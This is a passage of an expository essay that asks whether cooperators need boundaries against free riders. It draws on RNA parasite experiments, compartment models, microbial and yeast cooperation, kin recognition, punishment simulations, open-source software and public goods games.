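Suppose some RNAs fold into catalysts that copy whatever RNA they meet. Most copying errors ruin the catalyst but leave a molecule that the working catalysts can still copy. Biochemists call such a free rider a *parasite*. As Mizuuchi and Ichihashi explain in *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* (2021), a parasite can lose the part of its sequence that formed the catalyst and still serve as a template. Shorter chains usually take less time to copy. In a well-stirred solution every molecule has the same access to the catalysts, so the shortest multiply faster than the rest.

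In 1967, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman mixed the RNA of a virus called Qβ with the viral enzyme that copies it. Selection for fast copying removed 83% of the genome, according to *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites* (Matsumura, Kun and colleagues, 2016). The shortened RNAs could keep multiplying because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. If the RNAs had needed to produce it themselves, losing the long ones would have stopped all copying.

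### Sorting by random division

Szathmáry and Demeter proposed a way out in 1987, now known as the *stochastic corrector model*. As Laurent, Peliti and Lacoste summarise it in *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* (2019), small groups of molecules grow inside compartments, and each full compartment divides its contents at random between two daughters. An example with invented numbers shows why that helps:

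1. A full compartment holds 4 catalysts and 4 parasites, and each daughter gets 4 of these molecules at random. About half the daughters get two of each kind. About a quarter get three or four catalysts, and another quarter get one or none.
2. The daughters grow back to 8 molecules. Parasites multiply 1.5 times as fast as catalysts, so a daughter that started with two of each ends up with about 45% catalysts. One that started with three catalysts ends up with about 71%.
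3. Daughters with more catalysts fill up sooner and divide more often. If they divide in proportion to the number of catalysts they started with, the catalysts' share of the whole population rises from 50% to about 53%. If all daughters divided equally often, it would fall to about 46%.

Random division keeps recreating the differences between groups, which the two sealed groups of 100 gradually lost. This works only if the compartments are small. With 800 molecules in each instead of 8, nearly every daughter would be within four percentage points of its parent's mix, and selection between compartments would have little variation to act on.

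The model also needs compartments that grow and divide as their contents multiply. Matsumura and colleagues point out that controlling this growth and division would seem to require molecules that had already evolved, so they tested a simpler arrangement in which compartments form, break up and form again without help from their contents.

### Walls without selection

Their experiment used a ribozyme (an RNA catalyst) that produces an orange glow when it cuts another RNA. The researchers again supplied the Qβ enzyme, which copied the ribozyme. They ran the reaction in an undivided solution, in about a million tiny droplets surrounded by oil, and in droplets that a machine sorted, keeping only those that glowed. After three hours they pooled the RNA and put a small fixed amount into fresh ingredients for the next round.

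The ribozyme disappeared by round 4 in the undivided solution and had essentially disappeared by round 7 in the unselected droplets. When only glowing droplets went into the pool, more than 86% of the droplets in which RNA had multiplied still contained working ribozymes in round 9.

Walls alone only delayed the collapse. Every droplet contained the same enzyme, so a droplet full of parasites could contribute as much RNA to the next round as one full of ribozymes. The walls created variation between groups, but nothing favored the better groups until the machine discarded the others. In an undivided solution, the machine would have had nothing to sort. The experiment thus suggests that selection needed walls, though the researchers had chosen glowing as the criterion for success. Matsumura and colleagues expect natural selection to work without the machine if the useful RNA itself copies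 RNA, because droplets with more of it would then produce more RNA.

Ribozymes made up a larger share of the RNA when droplets started with fewer molecules. In round 9, they were 83% of the RNA when droplets started with an average of 0.6 molecules, and 28% when the average was 6.9. When molecules are distributed at random, about 73% of the droplets that contain any have exactly one at an average of 0.6, compared with fewer than 1% at 6.9. A ribozyme that starts alone shares its droplet with a parasite only if a copying error produces one.

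The selected droplets could recover even when parasites initially outnumbered ribozymes. In one test, Matsumura and colleagues began with four parasites for every ribozyme, and the parasites multiplied 1.46 times as fast. The ribozymes' share rose from 19% to 92% by round 3. Parasites never disappeared entirely, but according to the researchers' model, the most common survivors multiplied only 1.18 times as fast as the ribozyme, compared with 1.60 times for the parasites that won in the undivided solution. Faster parasites crowded out the ribozyme, so their droplets didn't glow and the machine discarded them.

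### RNAs that make their own enzyme

Laurent and colleagues worked out what happens without a machine. In their model some RNAs copy themselves and any parasites around them, while parasites can't copy anything. If parasites multiply much faster and each compartment has material for many new molecules, the calculation is short:

1. A compartment with no copiers doesn't grow.
2. In a compartment with both kinds, parasites use up nearly all the material. Only compartments that have copiers and no parasites add many copiers to the pool.
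3. Let λ be the average number of molecules that start a compartment and x the copiers' share of the pool. A compartment then starts with λ(1 − x) parasites on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−λ(1 − x)).
4. That chance is also the copiers' share of the next pool: x′ = e^(−λ(1 − x)).

If compartments start with an average of one molecule or fewer, the parasites vanish over repeated rounds of the calculation. With an average of two, copiers settle at about 20% of the pool, and with three, at about 6%. The model leaves out new mutations, which would keep producing parasites in a real population.

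In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016) tested an RNA that carries the instructions for its own copying enzyme. This "host" RNA is about 2,000 nucleotides long, and copying errors turn some of it into parasites about 220 nucleotides long. The researchers let the RNAs multiply for five hours, diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh ingredients, and repeated this for 19 rounds.

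In the undivided solution, parasites appeared within ten hours and came to outnumber hosts by about 100 to 1. Both then declined until the researchers could no longer detect them, and neither recovered in five more rounds. In droplets with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre, both also declined, but they recovered after about 45 hours and continued to rise and fall. When parasites had fallen to one for every four droplets, a host had a 78% chance of being in a droplet without a parasite, by the same formula as in Laurent and colleagues' model. Hosts multiplied in those droplets until parasites spread again.

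Of the RNA experiments, this one most clearly supports the claim that a boundary is necessary. The same molecules died out without droplets and persisted with them, and no machine selected which droplets to keep. This evidence covers only a solution in which molecules mix freely.

After another 24 rounds in droplets, the hosts had evolved resistance. When Bansho and colleagues mixed hosts with 100 times as many parasites, the original host hardly multiplied, while the evolved host multiplied about as much as the parasites did. Most of the difference came from the enzyme. When the researchers supplied the evolved enzyme directly, it copied host RNA but produced no detectable parasite RNA. The droplets determined which molecules were together, and the new enzyme also limited which of them benefited.

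In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020), Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues extended the experiment to 120 rounds, or 600 hours. The hosts survived alongside parasites of three different lengths. In direct competition with an early parasite, the original host less than doubled while the parasite multiplied about 200-fold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold against the same parasite. But new kinds of parasite had appeared by then, so resistance to one kind did not end free riding. These results come from a single run, and another might have gone differently.

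### How much mixing droplets can take

Between rounds of these experiments, the researchers stirred the droplets hard enough to make them fuse and divide. Stirring spreads parasites but also carries hosts into fresh droplets. In *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles* (2018), Furubayashi and Ichihashi simulated 6,000 compartments and replaced half of them with empty ones in every cycle. They varied the number of mixing events, each of which fused two random compartments and divided them again.

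| Mixing events per compartment in each cycle | What happens to the hosts |
|---|---|
| One third | They die out because they reach too few fresh compartments |
| One half | They survive because some of their compartments stay free of parasites |
| One | They die out after about 60 cycles because parasites reach all their compartments |
| Three | They survive because, after each crash, mixing separates some hosts from the parasites |

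Mixing therefore has no single limit beyond which it causes collapse. As with migration in Taylor's and Pichugin's models, the movement that spreads free riders also spreads successful cooperators. Recovery under heavy mixing requires many empty compartments. When Furubayashi and Ichihashi simulated only 100 compartments, the RNAs died out under most of the conditions they tried.

A much longer experiment produced the collapse that the 120-round run had avoided. In 2026, Yukawa and colleagues reported in *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* that they had moved RNAs from the earlier work into a reactor that continuously circulated the droplets and diluted them more often. Over 5,000 hours, or 1,600 generations, the RNAs lost much of their diversity and frequently died out. AZoLifeSciences' press account, *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive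 RNA to Extinction* (2026), attributes this to more frequent mixing. In their abstract, however, the researchers attribute the lost diversity mainly to the shorter time for reactions between dilutions, and the extinctions to highly competitive parasites and to hosts that had become worse at replicating. Because mixing and dilution both changed, comparing the two experiments can't show how much mixing the RNAs could have survived, but it does show that droplets alone don't guarantee survival.

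*Compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (2026) combines a model with measurements of how far stirring evens out the contents of droplets. Earlier models usually assumed that the droplets' contents are pooled completely after every round. If pooling is only partial, a droplet's mix partly carries over to the next round, and this strongly affects which RNAs persist.

Mizuuchi and Ichihashi say compartmentalization is the only effective way they know to prevent a surge of parasites. But they count clusters of slow-moving molecules as compartments even if nothing surrounds them. In *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) found that simulated replicators can survive through spatial patterns alone. The RNA evidence supports the need to separate cooperators from free riders more strongly than it supports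 the need for a physical boundary.

A permanent wall would also cause trouble, because parasites arise from the hosts themselves. A sealed droplet that started with only hosts would eventually contain parasites and have no way to get rid of them. In all the systems that lasted, the compartments repeatedly divided, mixed or re-formed.

### Bacteria that pay for a shared benefit

With bacteria, researchers can also control how much of a burden cooperation places on a cell. In 2009, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler used engineered bacteria to demonstrate the Simpson's paradox from the two-group example. The cooperators bore the burden of releasing a signal that turned on antibiotic resistance in any cell that received it, including free riders. The cooperators' share of the population fell within mixed groups but could still rise overall.

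Whether cooperators come out ahead depends heavily on when the cells are counted. Chuang and colleagues noted that the more cooperative groups have an advantage only while the cells are still multiplying rapidly. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* includes simulations of this kind of cooperation in which the groups grow for longer and reach the maximum size their surroundings allow. The less cooperative groups then catch up, and cooperators lose overall however well the groups separate them from free riders. Separation was also not enough in Matsumura and colleagues' unselected droplets.

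Cooperation in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* has a more lasting benefit. Its cells secrete a lubricant that lets a colony spread, or swarm, over soft surfaces to reach new food. The researchers engineered a strain that makes the lubricant in response to a sugar, so they could adjust how much it produced. A colony of producers reached the edge of a 9-centimetre dish within a day, while a colony of non-producers stayed less than 1 centimetre wide. In mixed colonies, the producers' share fell regardless of the starting proportions.

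The researchers used these measurements in the Price equation to calculate how much assortment the producers needed. If half the population are producers, their share rises only if relatedness is above 0.53. Once about half of a colony produces lubricant, additional producers help it little, so producers can displace non-producers completely only if relatedness is above 0.84. Dilution alone would make relatedness that high if colonies started with an average of 0.65 cells, so that most started with one cell or none. This is close to the 0.6 molecules per droplet that worked well for ribozymes. However, the actual colonies started with about a million cells, and the researchers caution that colonies with very few founders might behave differently.

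Wild *P. aeruginosa* need much less protection. They make the lubricant mainly when they have carbon to spare, so making it hinders their growth far less and cells that don't make it gain far less of an advantage. The researchers found that selection favours this regulated cooperation under a much wider range of conditions. How strict a boundary cooperators need therefore depends partly on how they cooperate, as it did for the conditional cooperators in the public goods models.

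### One founding cell or many

Most familiar plants and animals begin as a single cell. This *single-cell bottleneck* acts as a boundary in time. A free-riding mutant can still appear in a body and multiply there, but if one of the mutant cells founds a new body, every cell in that body is a free rider with no cooperators to exploit. *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, by Jahan, Larsen and colleagues, explains that a mutant can therefore profit from free riding for only one generation.

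Suppose 10% of a body's reproductive cells are free riders. With a single-cell bottleneck, one in ten new bodies consists only of free riders and the rest have none. If each new body grew from 100 random cells, practically all of them would include free riders, usually about ten each. F_ST is about 0.01 among bodies with 100 founders and 1 among bodies with a single founder. With a single founder, cooperation therefore spreads whenever its benefit to reproduction exceeds its harm. The bottleneck protects later generations more than the current body, where free-riding cells can still do serious damage, as in cancer.

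Bodies can also form by *aggregation*, in which separate, possibly unrelated cells come together. *Ecological Advantages and Evolutionary Limitations of Aggregative Multicellular Development* (Pentz, Márquez-Zacarías and colleagues, 2020) reports that many-celled life evolved at least 25 times and that most of these lineages grow from one cell. We would expect this from the membrane claim. But species that aggregate differ in many other ways from those that grow from one cell, so Pentz and colleagues engineered both kinds of group from the same single-celled yeast.

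In the "snowflake" yeast strain, daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, so each cluster is a clone. Cells of the "floc" strain make a sticky protein and clump together with other cells. Each day the researchers let the yeast grow for 24 hours, then favored the yeast that sank fastest. Aggregation seemed clearly better, since floc grew 35% faster than snowflake and sank 2.5 times as fast. According to the paper's summary, both figures come from yeast grown separately, but the results section describes a day of direct competition for growth.

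When the researchers kept both strains together through repeated rounds of growth and sinking, the outcome reversed. Snowflake yeast started at 2.5% of the population and drove floc extinct within ten days. Snowflake clusters don't make the sticky protein, but floc cells stuck to them and carried them down. Snowflakes made up a larger share of the big clumps than of the whole culture. Their share of the population fell during growth but rose by more during sinking.

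Floc had a kind of boundary, since its clumps tend to exclude single cells that don't make the sticky protein, but it didn't keep out whole clusters. The experiment shows that open aggregation can be the better strategy without free riders and still collapse once some arrive. It tested floc against only one kind of invader, so it doesn't show that every aggregating group would collapse.

One remedy would be for floc cells to stick only to their clonemates. Pentz and colleagues modelled such a "choosy" strain and found that it couldn't spread from low numbers in a population of ordinary floc, snowflake yeast or both. Rare choosy cells find few partners, so they form small clumps that sink slowly. A boundary that would protect an established group can therefore fail to spread because it puts the first few members that adopt it at a disadvantage.

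### Recognising relatives

Some species have *kin recognition*, in which cells cooperate selectively with those that carry matching molecules. These molecules act as labels that set the group's boundary. The best-studied aggregating species are the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* and the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When they starve, thousands of cells gather and build a structure that produces spores. Jahan and colleagues report that about 20% of the gathered cells die in the amoeba and more than 90% in the bacterium. A cell that avoids this sacrifice and becomes a spore is a free rider.

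In the laboratory, free riders of this kind readily appear and increase in both species. Jahan and colleagues cite, among other evidence, work on *D. discoideum* by Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011). Some of these free riders can't cooperate on their own, so a group made up only of them fails. In *M. xanthus* they have driven laboratory populations extinct. These experiments show that aggregation without enough sorting can be fatal, but they don't show how often wild groups encounter such free riders, because these ones arose from mutation in the laboratory.

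*D. discoideum* cells carry two surface proteins, TgrB1 and TgrC1, that vary greatly among strains. Cells with compatible versions stick together as they gather, and cells with sufficiently different versions separate. In one experiment, this separation kept a free-riding strain out of the final spore-bearing structure. But groups that separate early can fuse later, and laboratory mixtures of *D. discoideum* strains sort only weakly overall. Several related species sort into mostly separate groups.

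Colonies of *M. xanthus* merge with close relatives but leave a visible gap where they meet an unrelated colony. Jahan and colleagues caution that this barrier may not have evolved to keep free riders out, because isolated laboratory strains quickly became incompatible with each other and with their ancestors. A barrier can therefore arise as a side effect of other changes and still affect who benefits from cooperation.

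A label shows a cell's ancestry rather than its behaviour. A cell that mutates and stops cooperating normally keeps the same label as the rest of its clone, so recognition doesn't stop it. A single-cell bottleneck eventually separates the mutant's descendants from the cooperators, but aggregating species don't go through one.

Even so, groups of wild *D. discoideum* are nearly clones, with relatedness between 0.86 and 0.97 in spore-bearing structures collected in nature. Much of this relatedness probably comes from where the cells live. The amoebas reproduce by dividing in two, and in the laboratory, different strains form largely separate patches even when their founding spores are only a couple of millimetres apart. Crowding also separates cells that start out mixed. In a growing colony, only a small fraction of the cells at the edge have room to divide, and their offspring crowd out the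 others until each sector consists largely of one clone. A mutant's descendants can then end up in their own sector without a wall or label to keep them there.

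## Can groups cooperate without a boundary?

A group might be able to let anybody in if processes like crowding can keep cooperators and free riders apart without a boundary, or if other processes can remove the advantage of free riding.

*A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) gives the most general form of this argument. A cooperator can make up for its sacrifice only if it receives enough help from others, and how that help reaches it doesn't affect natural selection. Suppose each cooperator in a group of N gives up c to produce a benefit b, which all N members share equally.

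1. A cooperator gets b/N from its own contribution and b/N from each other cooperator in its group. If there are e_C others on average, it ends up with (e_C + 1)b/N − c.
2. A free rider whose group contains e_D cooperators on average ends up with e_D b/N.
3. Cooperators therefore do better if e_C − e_D > cN/b − 1.

With the pasture's figures (ten households, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3), the right-hand side is about 2.33. Across many such pastures, a household that clears ditches would need at least 2.33 more ditch-clearing neighbours, on average, than a household that doesn't. If households end up together at random, the average difference is zero.

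For a population divided into groups, this is the F_ST condition in another form, but it also covers cases without lasting groups or relatives. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine bacteria that make a useful enzyme if they carry either of two genes, A or B. An experimenter always pairs carriers of A with carriers of B, and pairs the remaining bacteria, which make no enzyme, with each other. No carrier helps another carrier of the same gene, yet both genes spread. The same reasoning applies to cooperation between two species.

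Rosas (2010) replies in *Beyond inclusive fitness?* that this approach changes what "altruism" means. That matters to biologists who want to reserve the word for a narrower class of behaviour, but the membrane claim is about sacrifices, whatever we call them. A bigger limitation, which Fletcher and Doebeli acknowledge, is that their condition doesn't identify what brings cooperators and help together. That could be a boundary or something else, so we have to check whether each mechanism turns anyone away or excludes anyone from the benefit.

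### Sorting without walls

Colizzi and Hogeweg simulated RNA-like molecules on a grid where each site holds at most one molecule. Copiers copy their neighbours when a nearby site is empty. Parasites copy nothing, and copiers bind to them more readily than to each other.

Because the molecules move slowly, they form travelling waves. Copiers at the front spread into empty sites, and parasites behind them multiply by exploiting them. The parasites then run out of copiers and die, which leaves empty sites for another wave. Parasites destroy every cluster they catch up with, but by then other copiers have spread elsewhere.

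Parasites made the copiers better at copying. Without parasites, selection favoured molecules that spent less time copying others, until they bound to each other just often enough to survive. When Colizzi and Hogeweg stirred that population, it died out. With parasites that attracted copiers at least 1.7 times as strongly as other copiers did, the binding rate rose to the highest value the model allowed, because the parasites cleared large areas and the fastest copiers filled them first.

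This model is a counterexample to the claim that cooperators need a boundary, because none of its clusters has an edge that keeps parasites out. Cooperators still need distance, which slow movement provides. Copiers last indefinitely on the grid as a whole, although each cluster eventually disappears.

Sorting can also happen among individuals that move. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (Joshi, Couzin and colleagues, 2017) simulates animals that move under their own power and microbes that drift in a fluid. Each individual inherits a tendency to cooperate or not, and a tendency to stay close to its neighbours. Cooperators get nothing back from their own contributions, and individuals can't tell who cooperates. Offspring start life at random locations, so relatives don't stay together.

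The simulations began with only free riders that didn't tend to stick together. Cooperation still evolved and persisted, though its level rose and fell. When cooperators happened to be stickier than free riders, they formed groups with each other and did well. Stickier free riders then gained by joining those groups, and free riders caught up about one generation later. Cooperation was least common when individuals moved so little or so much that groups couldn't form.

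This seems to be cooperation with open entry, since any individual that stays close enough is a member. However, Joshi and colleagues traced how the sorting arose in runs where the benefit of cooperating was 1,000 times its cost, so assortment only had to exceed 0.001 for cooperation to spread. With a benefit of three times the cost, as in the pasture, assortment would have to exceed a third, and chance differences in stickiness are unlikely to produce that much.

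### Punishing free riders or avoiding them

In the simulations of Krasnow and colleagues, free riders stay in the group and other members punish them into cooperating. Individuals play in groups of 5 to 25. A cooperator gives up 1 unit to give each member, including itself, a benefit of 0.2 to 1, depending on the simulation. Any member can then punish a free rider by giving up 1 unit to take 0.9 away from it. The free rider remembers who punished it and from then on cooperates whenever that individual is in its group.

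A punisher therefore gives something up now and may gain from the free rider's later cooperation. If the benefit is 0.8, the punisher recovers what it gave up once the punishment has led the free rider to cooperate twice. Krasnow and colleagues set up the simulations so that two individuals could expect to meet between 16 and 100 more times. They let the tendency to punish and the tendency to cooperate unprompted evolve separately, so an individual could cooperate and leave the punishing to others.

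In one run with groups of five, a benefit of 0.8 and about 50 expected meetings, individuals evolved to punish free riding about 20% of the time. A free rider therefore had a 59% chance of being punished by at least one of the other four, and individuals cooperated unprompted about 90% of the time. In groups of 20, individuals needed to punish only about 10% of free riding to keep cooperation at 90% or more. When Krasnow and colleagues removed the free riders' memory, punishment almost disappeared, and unprompted cooperation in the comparable run fell to 2% or 3%.

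These results are strong evidence against the idea that only selection between groups, or a rule about entry, can control free riding. But the assumptions favour cooperation in two ways.

One is the size of the benefit to each member. Every member gets 0.8 from a contribution, so in a group of 20 it produces 16 in total, and the contributor loses a net 0.2. By comparison, a household that clears the ditches in the ten-household pasture loses 0.7. Differences in the benefit per member accounted for about 80% of the variation in unprompted cooperation across the simulations.

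The other is that individuals keep meeting each other. In some simulations Krasnow and colleagues reshuffled the groups every round, but only within a population of 50 to 250 that nobody entered or left during a lifetime. Offspring went to random populations, so families didn't stay together. If strangers kept arriving and leaving, a punisher would often give up 1 to reform someone it would never meet again. So punishment in this model can work without excluding anyone, but it probably needs a limit on turnover.

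Punishment can also sustain behaviour that does not benefit the group. Krasnow and colleagues describe an earlier model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which punishers also punish cooperators who fail to punish. This can sustain almost any behaviour. Krasnow and colleagues doubt that people behave this way, and they did not let individuals in their own simulations punish cooperators.

Individuals can also stop helping free riders. A player using the strategy "tit-for-tat" cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. Fletcher and Doebeli count this as a source of assortment, because cooperators receive more cooperation than free riders do, even if everyone meets at random. Tit-for-tat can work between two players only if the chance that they will meet again is greater than the helper's loss divided by the partner's gain. If the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 3,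 that chance has to be more than one in three. Fletcher and Doebeli also cite a model in which individuals leave partners who cooperate too little.

Both strategies exclude free riders from benefits one relationship at a time. *Using Social Network Methods to Test for Assortment of Prosociality* describes reciprocity as requiring individuals to exclude those who don't reciprocate. No one has to decide who belongs to the group, but each individual maintains something like a boundary of its own.

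This is much harder when many people share one good. A household that stops clearing ditches because one neighbour is idle also harms the eight still working. Krasnow and colleagues object that withdrawal protects cooperators from exploitation only by giving up what they could have produced together.

### Goods worth producing alone

Suppose one household owns half the cattle on the pasture and so gets half the grazing. Each day it spends clearing the ditches now returns 1.5 for the 1 it puts in, so it gains even if all its neighbours stay home. Mancur Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from the shared good to provide it alone. He also noticed that the smaller members then tend to exploit the larger one.

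The large household's own clearing no longer poses a free-rider problem, because it is no longer a net sacrifice. But the problem can come back if anyone may enter. If newcomers double the number of cattle, the household's share of the grazing falls to a quarter, and a day's clearing returns only 0.75. A privileged group can ignore newcomers when the good is nonrival, like a lighthouse, or when there are too few newcomers to matter.

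But evolution depends on whether cooperators do better than free riders, not on whether cooperating is worthwhile. In a pair, for example, a cooperator might give up 1 to produce 3, which is split equally. If its partner is a free rider, the cooperator gains 0.5 and the free rider gains 1.5. Fletcher and Doebeli point out that if every group contains exactly one cooperator, free riders outcompete cooperators no matter how much a cooperator gets back from its own work. If groups form at random, cooperators increase as long as their own share of what they produce exceeds the cost.

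Open-source software, which anyone may use, copy and modify, is perhaps the best human example of an open good. A programmer who fixes a fault because it interferes with her work loses almost nothing by sharing the fix, since the program works just as well for her if a million more people use it. Companies pay engineers to work on Linux, an operating system that their competitors also use, because their businesses depend on it.

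A single lasting group that cooperated without a boundary would refute the claim that cooperation requires one. Open-source software comes close, but its most reliable contributions often aren't sacrifices. Work that no contributor needs badly enough can go undone. When researchers discovered the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, OpenSSL, a free program that protected much of the web's traffic, had only one full-time developer.

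Open-source projects also depend on a boundary around who makes decisions, even though anyone can use the software. Anyone can propose a change to Linux, but only a limited number of maintainers choose what goes into the official version. Someone they turn down can still copy the code and start a separate project. In 2024 a software engineer discovered that someone using the name Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils, after spending more than two years earning its maintainer's trust. The attacker could already use XZ Utils for free, but had to become a maintainer to change what everyone else received.

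### Free riders that a group can use

A group that already has enough contributors would not be better off if its free riders contributed too, although the arguments so far assume it would. *Beneficial laggards* (Boza and Számadó, 2010) discusses lions, which need several hunters to surround large prey but gain little from additional ones. Some lions regularly hang back, and the others don't punish them.

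Suppose five lions live together and at least three must hunt to make a kill. In this invented example, the kill is worth 10 and each hunter loses 1 through the effort. All five share the kill equally, so each gets 2, which leaves the hunters 1 ahead and the two that stay behind 2 ahead. But if one of the three hunters also stays behind, there is no kill and it gets nothing. Once the number of hunters falls to three, none of them gains by free riding.

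Boza and Számadó simulated groups of five with thresholds like this one, in which groups competed for territory and individuals competed for success. When only groups competed, and only with their neighbours, the average number of cooperators settled at exactly the threshold. Groups with more cooperators wasted effort and did worse. At moderate costs, individuals in well-mixed populations also specialised in either hunting or defending the territory. A lion that looks like a free rider during the hunt may therefore contribute by defending the territory.

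A group can tolerate only so many laggards. If five more lions join the meal without hunting, each share falls to 1 and the hunters only break even. When only individuals competed in the simulations, cooperation also collapsed if the population started with too few cooperators or if cooperators had to give up too much.

*A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar effect in yeast. Some yeast cells secrete invertase, an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars outside the cell. Non-producers consume those sugars without making the enzyme. Not making it gave them a 4% advantage when the researchers made producers secrete it where it had no use. When the two types grew separately, producers divided about 20% faster than non-producers. Yet among populations grown on plates until the sugar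 ran out, those that started as a mixture of the two ended up largest.

This seems to be because yeast uses sugar wastefully when sugar is plentiful. A population of only producers releases simple sugars quickly and grows fast, but it produces fewer cells from each unit of sugar. Non-producers slow this down. Pedroso (2023) notes in *The costs of too much cooperation* that non-producers would no longer help if producers could match their output to the supply of table sugar.

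Pedroso generalises the point with a simple model. If a share x of a group cooperates, the cooperators contribute √x and the free riders contribute 1 − x in some other way, such as by reproducing faster. The group's total is 1 if everyone or nobody cooperates, and 1.25 if a quarter do. He chose these functions only to illustrate two conditions, that each additional cooperator adds less than the last and that free riders contribute something else of value. A group also needs enough cooperators to hold together.

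The yeast experiment is weaker evidence against boundaries than it may appear. MacLean and colleagues estimate that competition would settle at 38% producers in well-mixed cultures and 46% in poorly mixed ones. In their model, a population at this equilibrium is more productive than one with only producers, but less productive than it could be. The group would therefore do better if something controlled the number of free riders.

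Producers also keep part of the benefit, because the enzyme stays near the cell that made it, so non-producers get less even though they remain in the group. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* reports that producers become more common on sparse plates, where non-producers are too far away to get much sugar, and less common on crowded ones. Cells that grow in clumps probably capture more of the sugar they release. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* describes keeping part of a shared product as one way microbes protect themselves from free riders.

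It is also unclear how much of this happens outside the laboratory. MacLean and colleagues say that about 10% of yeast strains don't secrete invertase. But *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast* (Bozdag and Greig, 2014) examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them produced it.

Pedroso says free riders can also benefit a group by acting as a reserve. Many insect colonies contain inactive workers that start working when others die or tire. Bumble bees cool the nest by fanning their wings, and some start only at higher temperatures than others, so more bees fan as the nest gets hotter. Pedroso calls the idle workers free riders because, until they start working, they live off the others and run fewer risks. He anticipates the objection that a worker who eventually helps isn't a free rider, and answers that excluding such workers would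 hide a real conflict of interest. His answer is reasonable for a worker that stays idle most of its life. But the colony benefits only because these workers will contribute when it needs them, which isn't true of free riders in general.

### Free riders as seeds

In one case, free riders allow a group to reproduce. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can form a mat on the surface of a broth, where there is more oxygen. The cells make a glue that holds the mat together. Mutants that make no glue grow faster and spread through the mat until it falls apart. But a mutant that leaves a collapsing mat can found a new one if one of its descendants mutates back to making glue.

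*Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) turned this into a life cycle. A mat had six days to produce some glueless cells without falling apart. Those cells then had three days to produce new glue-makers, and a single colony of the most common glue-making type founded the next mat. In a first trial, all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation.

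The researchers then arranged 120 lines in 15 populations of eight and replaced each line that failed with a copy of a surviving line from the same population. After ten generations every population still had living lines, and these left more new mats than their ancestors, although each mat contained fewer cells. One line had evolved a genetic switch that turned glue production on and off quickly and reliably. Hammerschmidt and colleagues conclude that the success of the mats had become decoupled from the success of their cells. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), written with several of the original researchers, later discussed the limits of this description.

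For comparison, Hammerschmidt and colleagues removed the free riders and founded each new mat directly from a glue-maker, an approach that seems to follow from the membrane claim. The Max Planck Society's *From single cells to multicellular life* reports that the mats improved under both treatments, as long as they competed with each other. But the decoupling and the life cycle developed only when free riders served as seeds.

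The experiment shows that a group doesn't always gain by getting rid of its free riders. It still relied on boundaries, because every mat grew in its own glass container, where free riders from other mats couldn't enter. In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues had cells from different lines compete during the glueless phase. Selection then favoured fast cell growth at the expense of traits that benefited the mat. Keeping the lines separate was therefore important during the free-riding phase as well as the mat phase.

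But groups can depend on a boundary that they don't make or maintain. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* suggests that reeds in a pond could provide one for mats in nature, by giving each mat a separate stem to form around.

### What is left of the claim

Groups can cooperate without turning anyone away, but cooperation seems hard to sustain without some limit on mixing. If cooperators make a net sacrifice whatever others do, and everybody meets at random, cooperators and free riders receive the same amount of help from others, and the free riders keep what the cooperators give up. Slow movement, repeated meetings and separate reeds all prevent this, and a fence or an entry rule can too.

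Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013) challenge even this weaker claim in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, arguing that altruism can evolve with almost no assortment if free riders compete with each other. In the pasture, a household that clears ditches ends up 0.7 worse off than if it had stayed home. If idle households spent their free time stealing from each other, and each lost more than 0.7 that way, clearing ditches would be the better choice even if everyone mixed at random. Some free riding would probably remain, because thieves would have fewer rivals as their numbers fell.

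Doncaster and colleagues think competition is so widespread that selection will often favour altruism for this reason. If they are right, the membrane argument is weakest at its second step, the claim that free riders do better than the contributors beside them. That claim also fails, at least in part, for the threshold hunts and the privileged pasture, because a hunter or a large household can lose by free riding. A group whose members would each gain by stopping work has much more reason to restrict entry, particularly if members come and go too quickly to learn who did the work.

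## Do people cooperate more when a group controls who belongs?

Economists study free riding by having people play a *public goods game* for real money. In a typical version, four players get 20 tokens each and privately decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among the four, regardless of who contributed. So each token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who contributed it.

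If all four players contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player loses 0.6 tokens for each token they contribute.

Players usually start by contributing about half of what they have, and then give less and less. Much of the decline seems to come from conditional cooperators, who give if others do. In *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (2013), Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues asked 120 students how much they would contribute for each average amount the rest of their group might give. In the standard game, about 41% were conditional cooperators and 26% were free riders. When both kinds play together, the conditional cooperators see how little the free riders give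 and cut back.

In the standard game, players can't leave their group or exclude anyone from it. Experimenters have also let players choose which group to join, or let a group's members decide whom to admit, to test how much a boundary affects cooperation.

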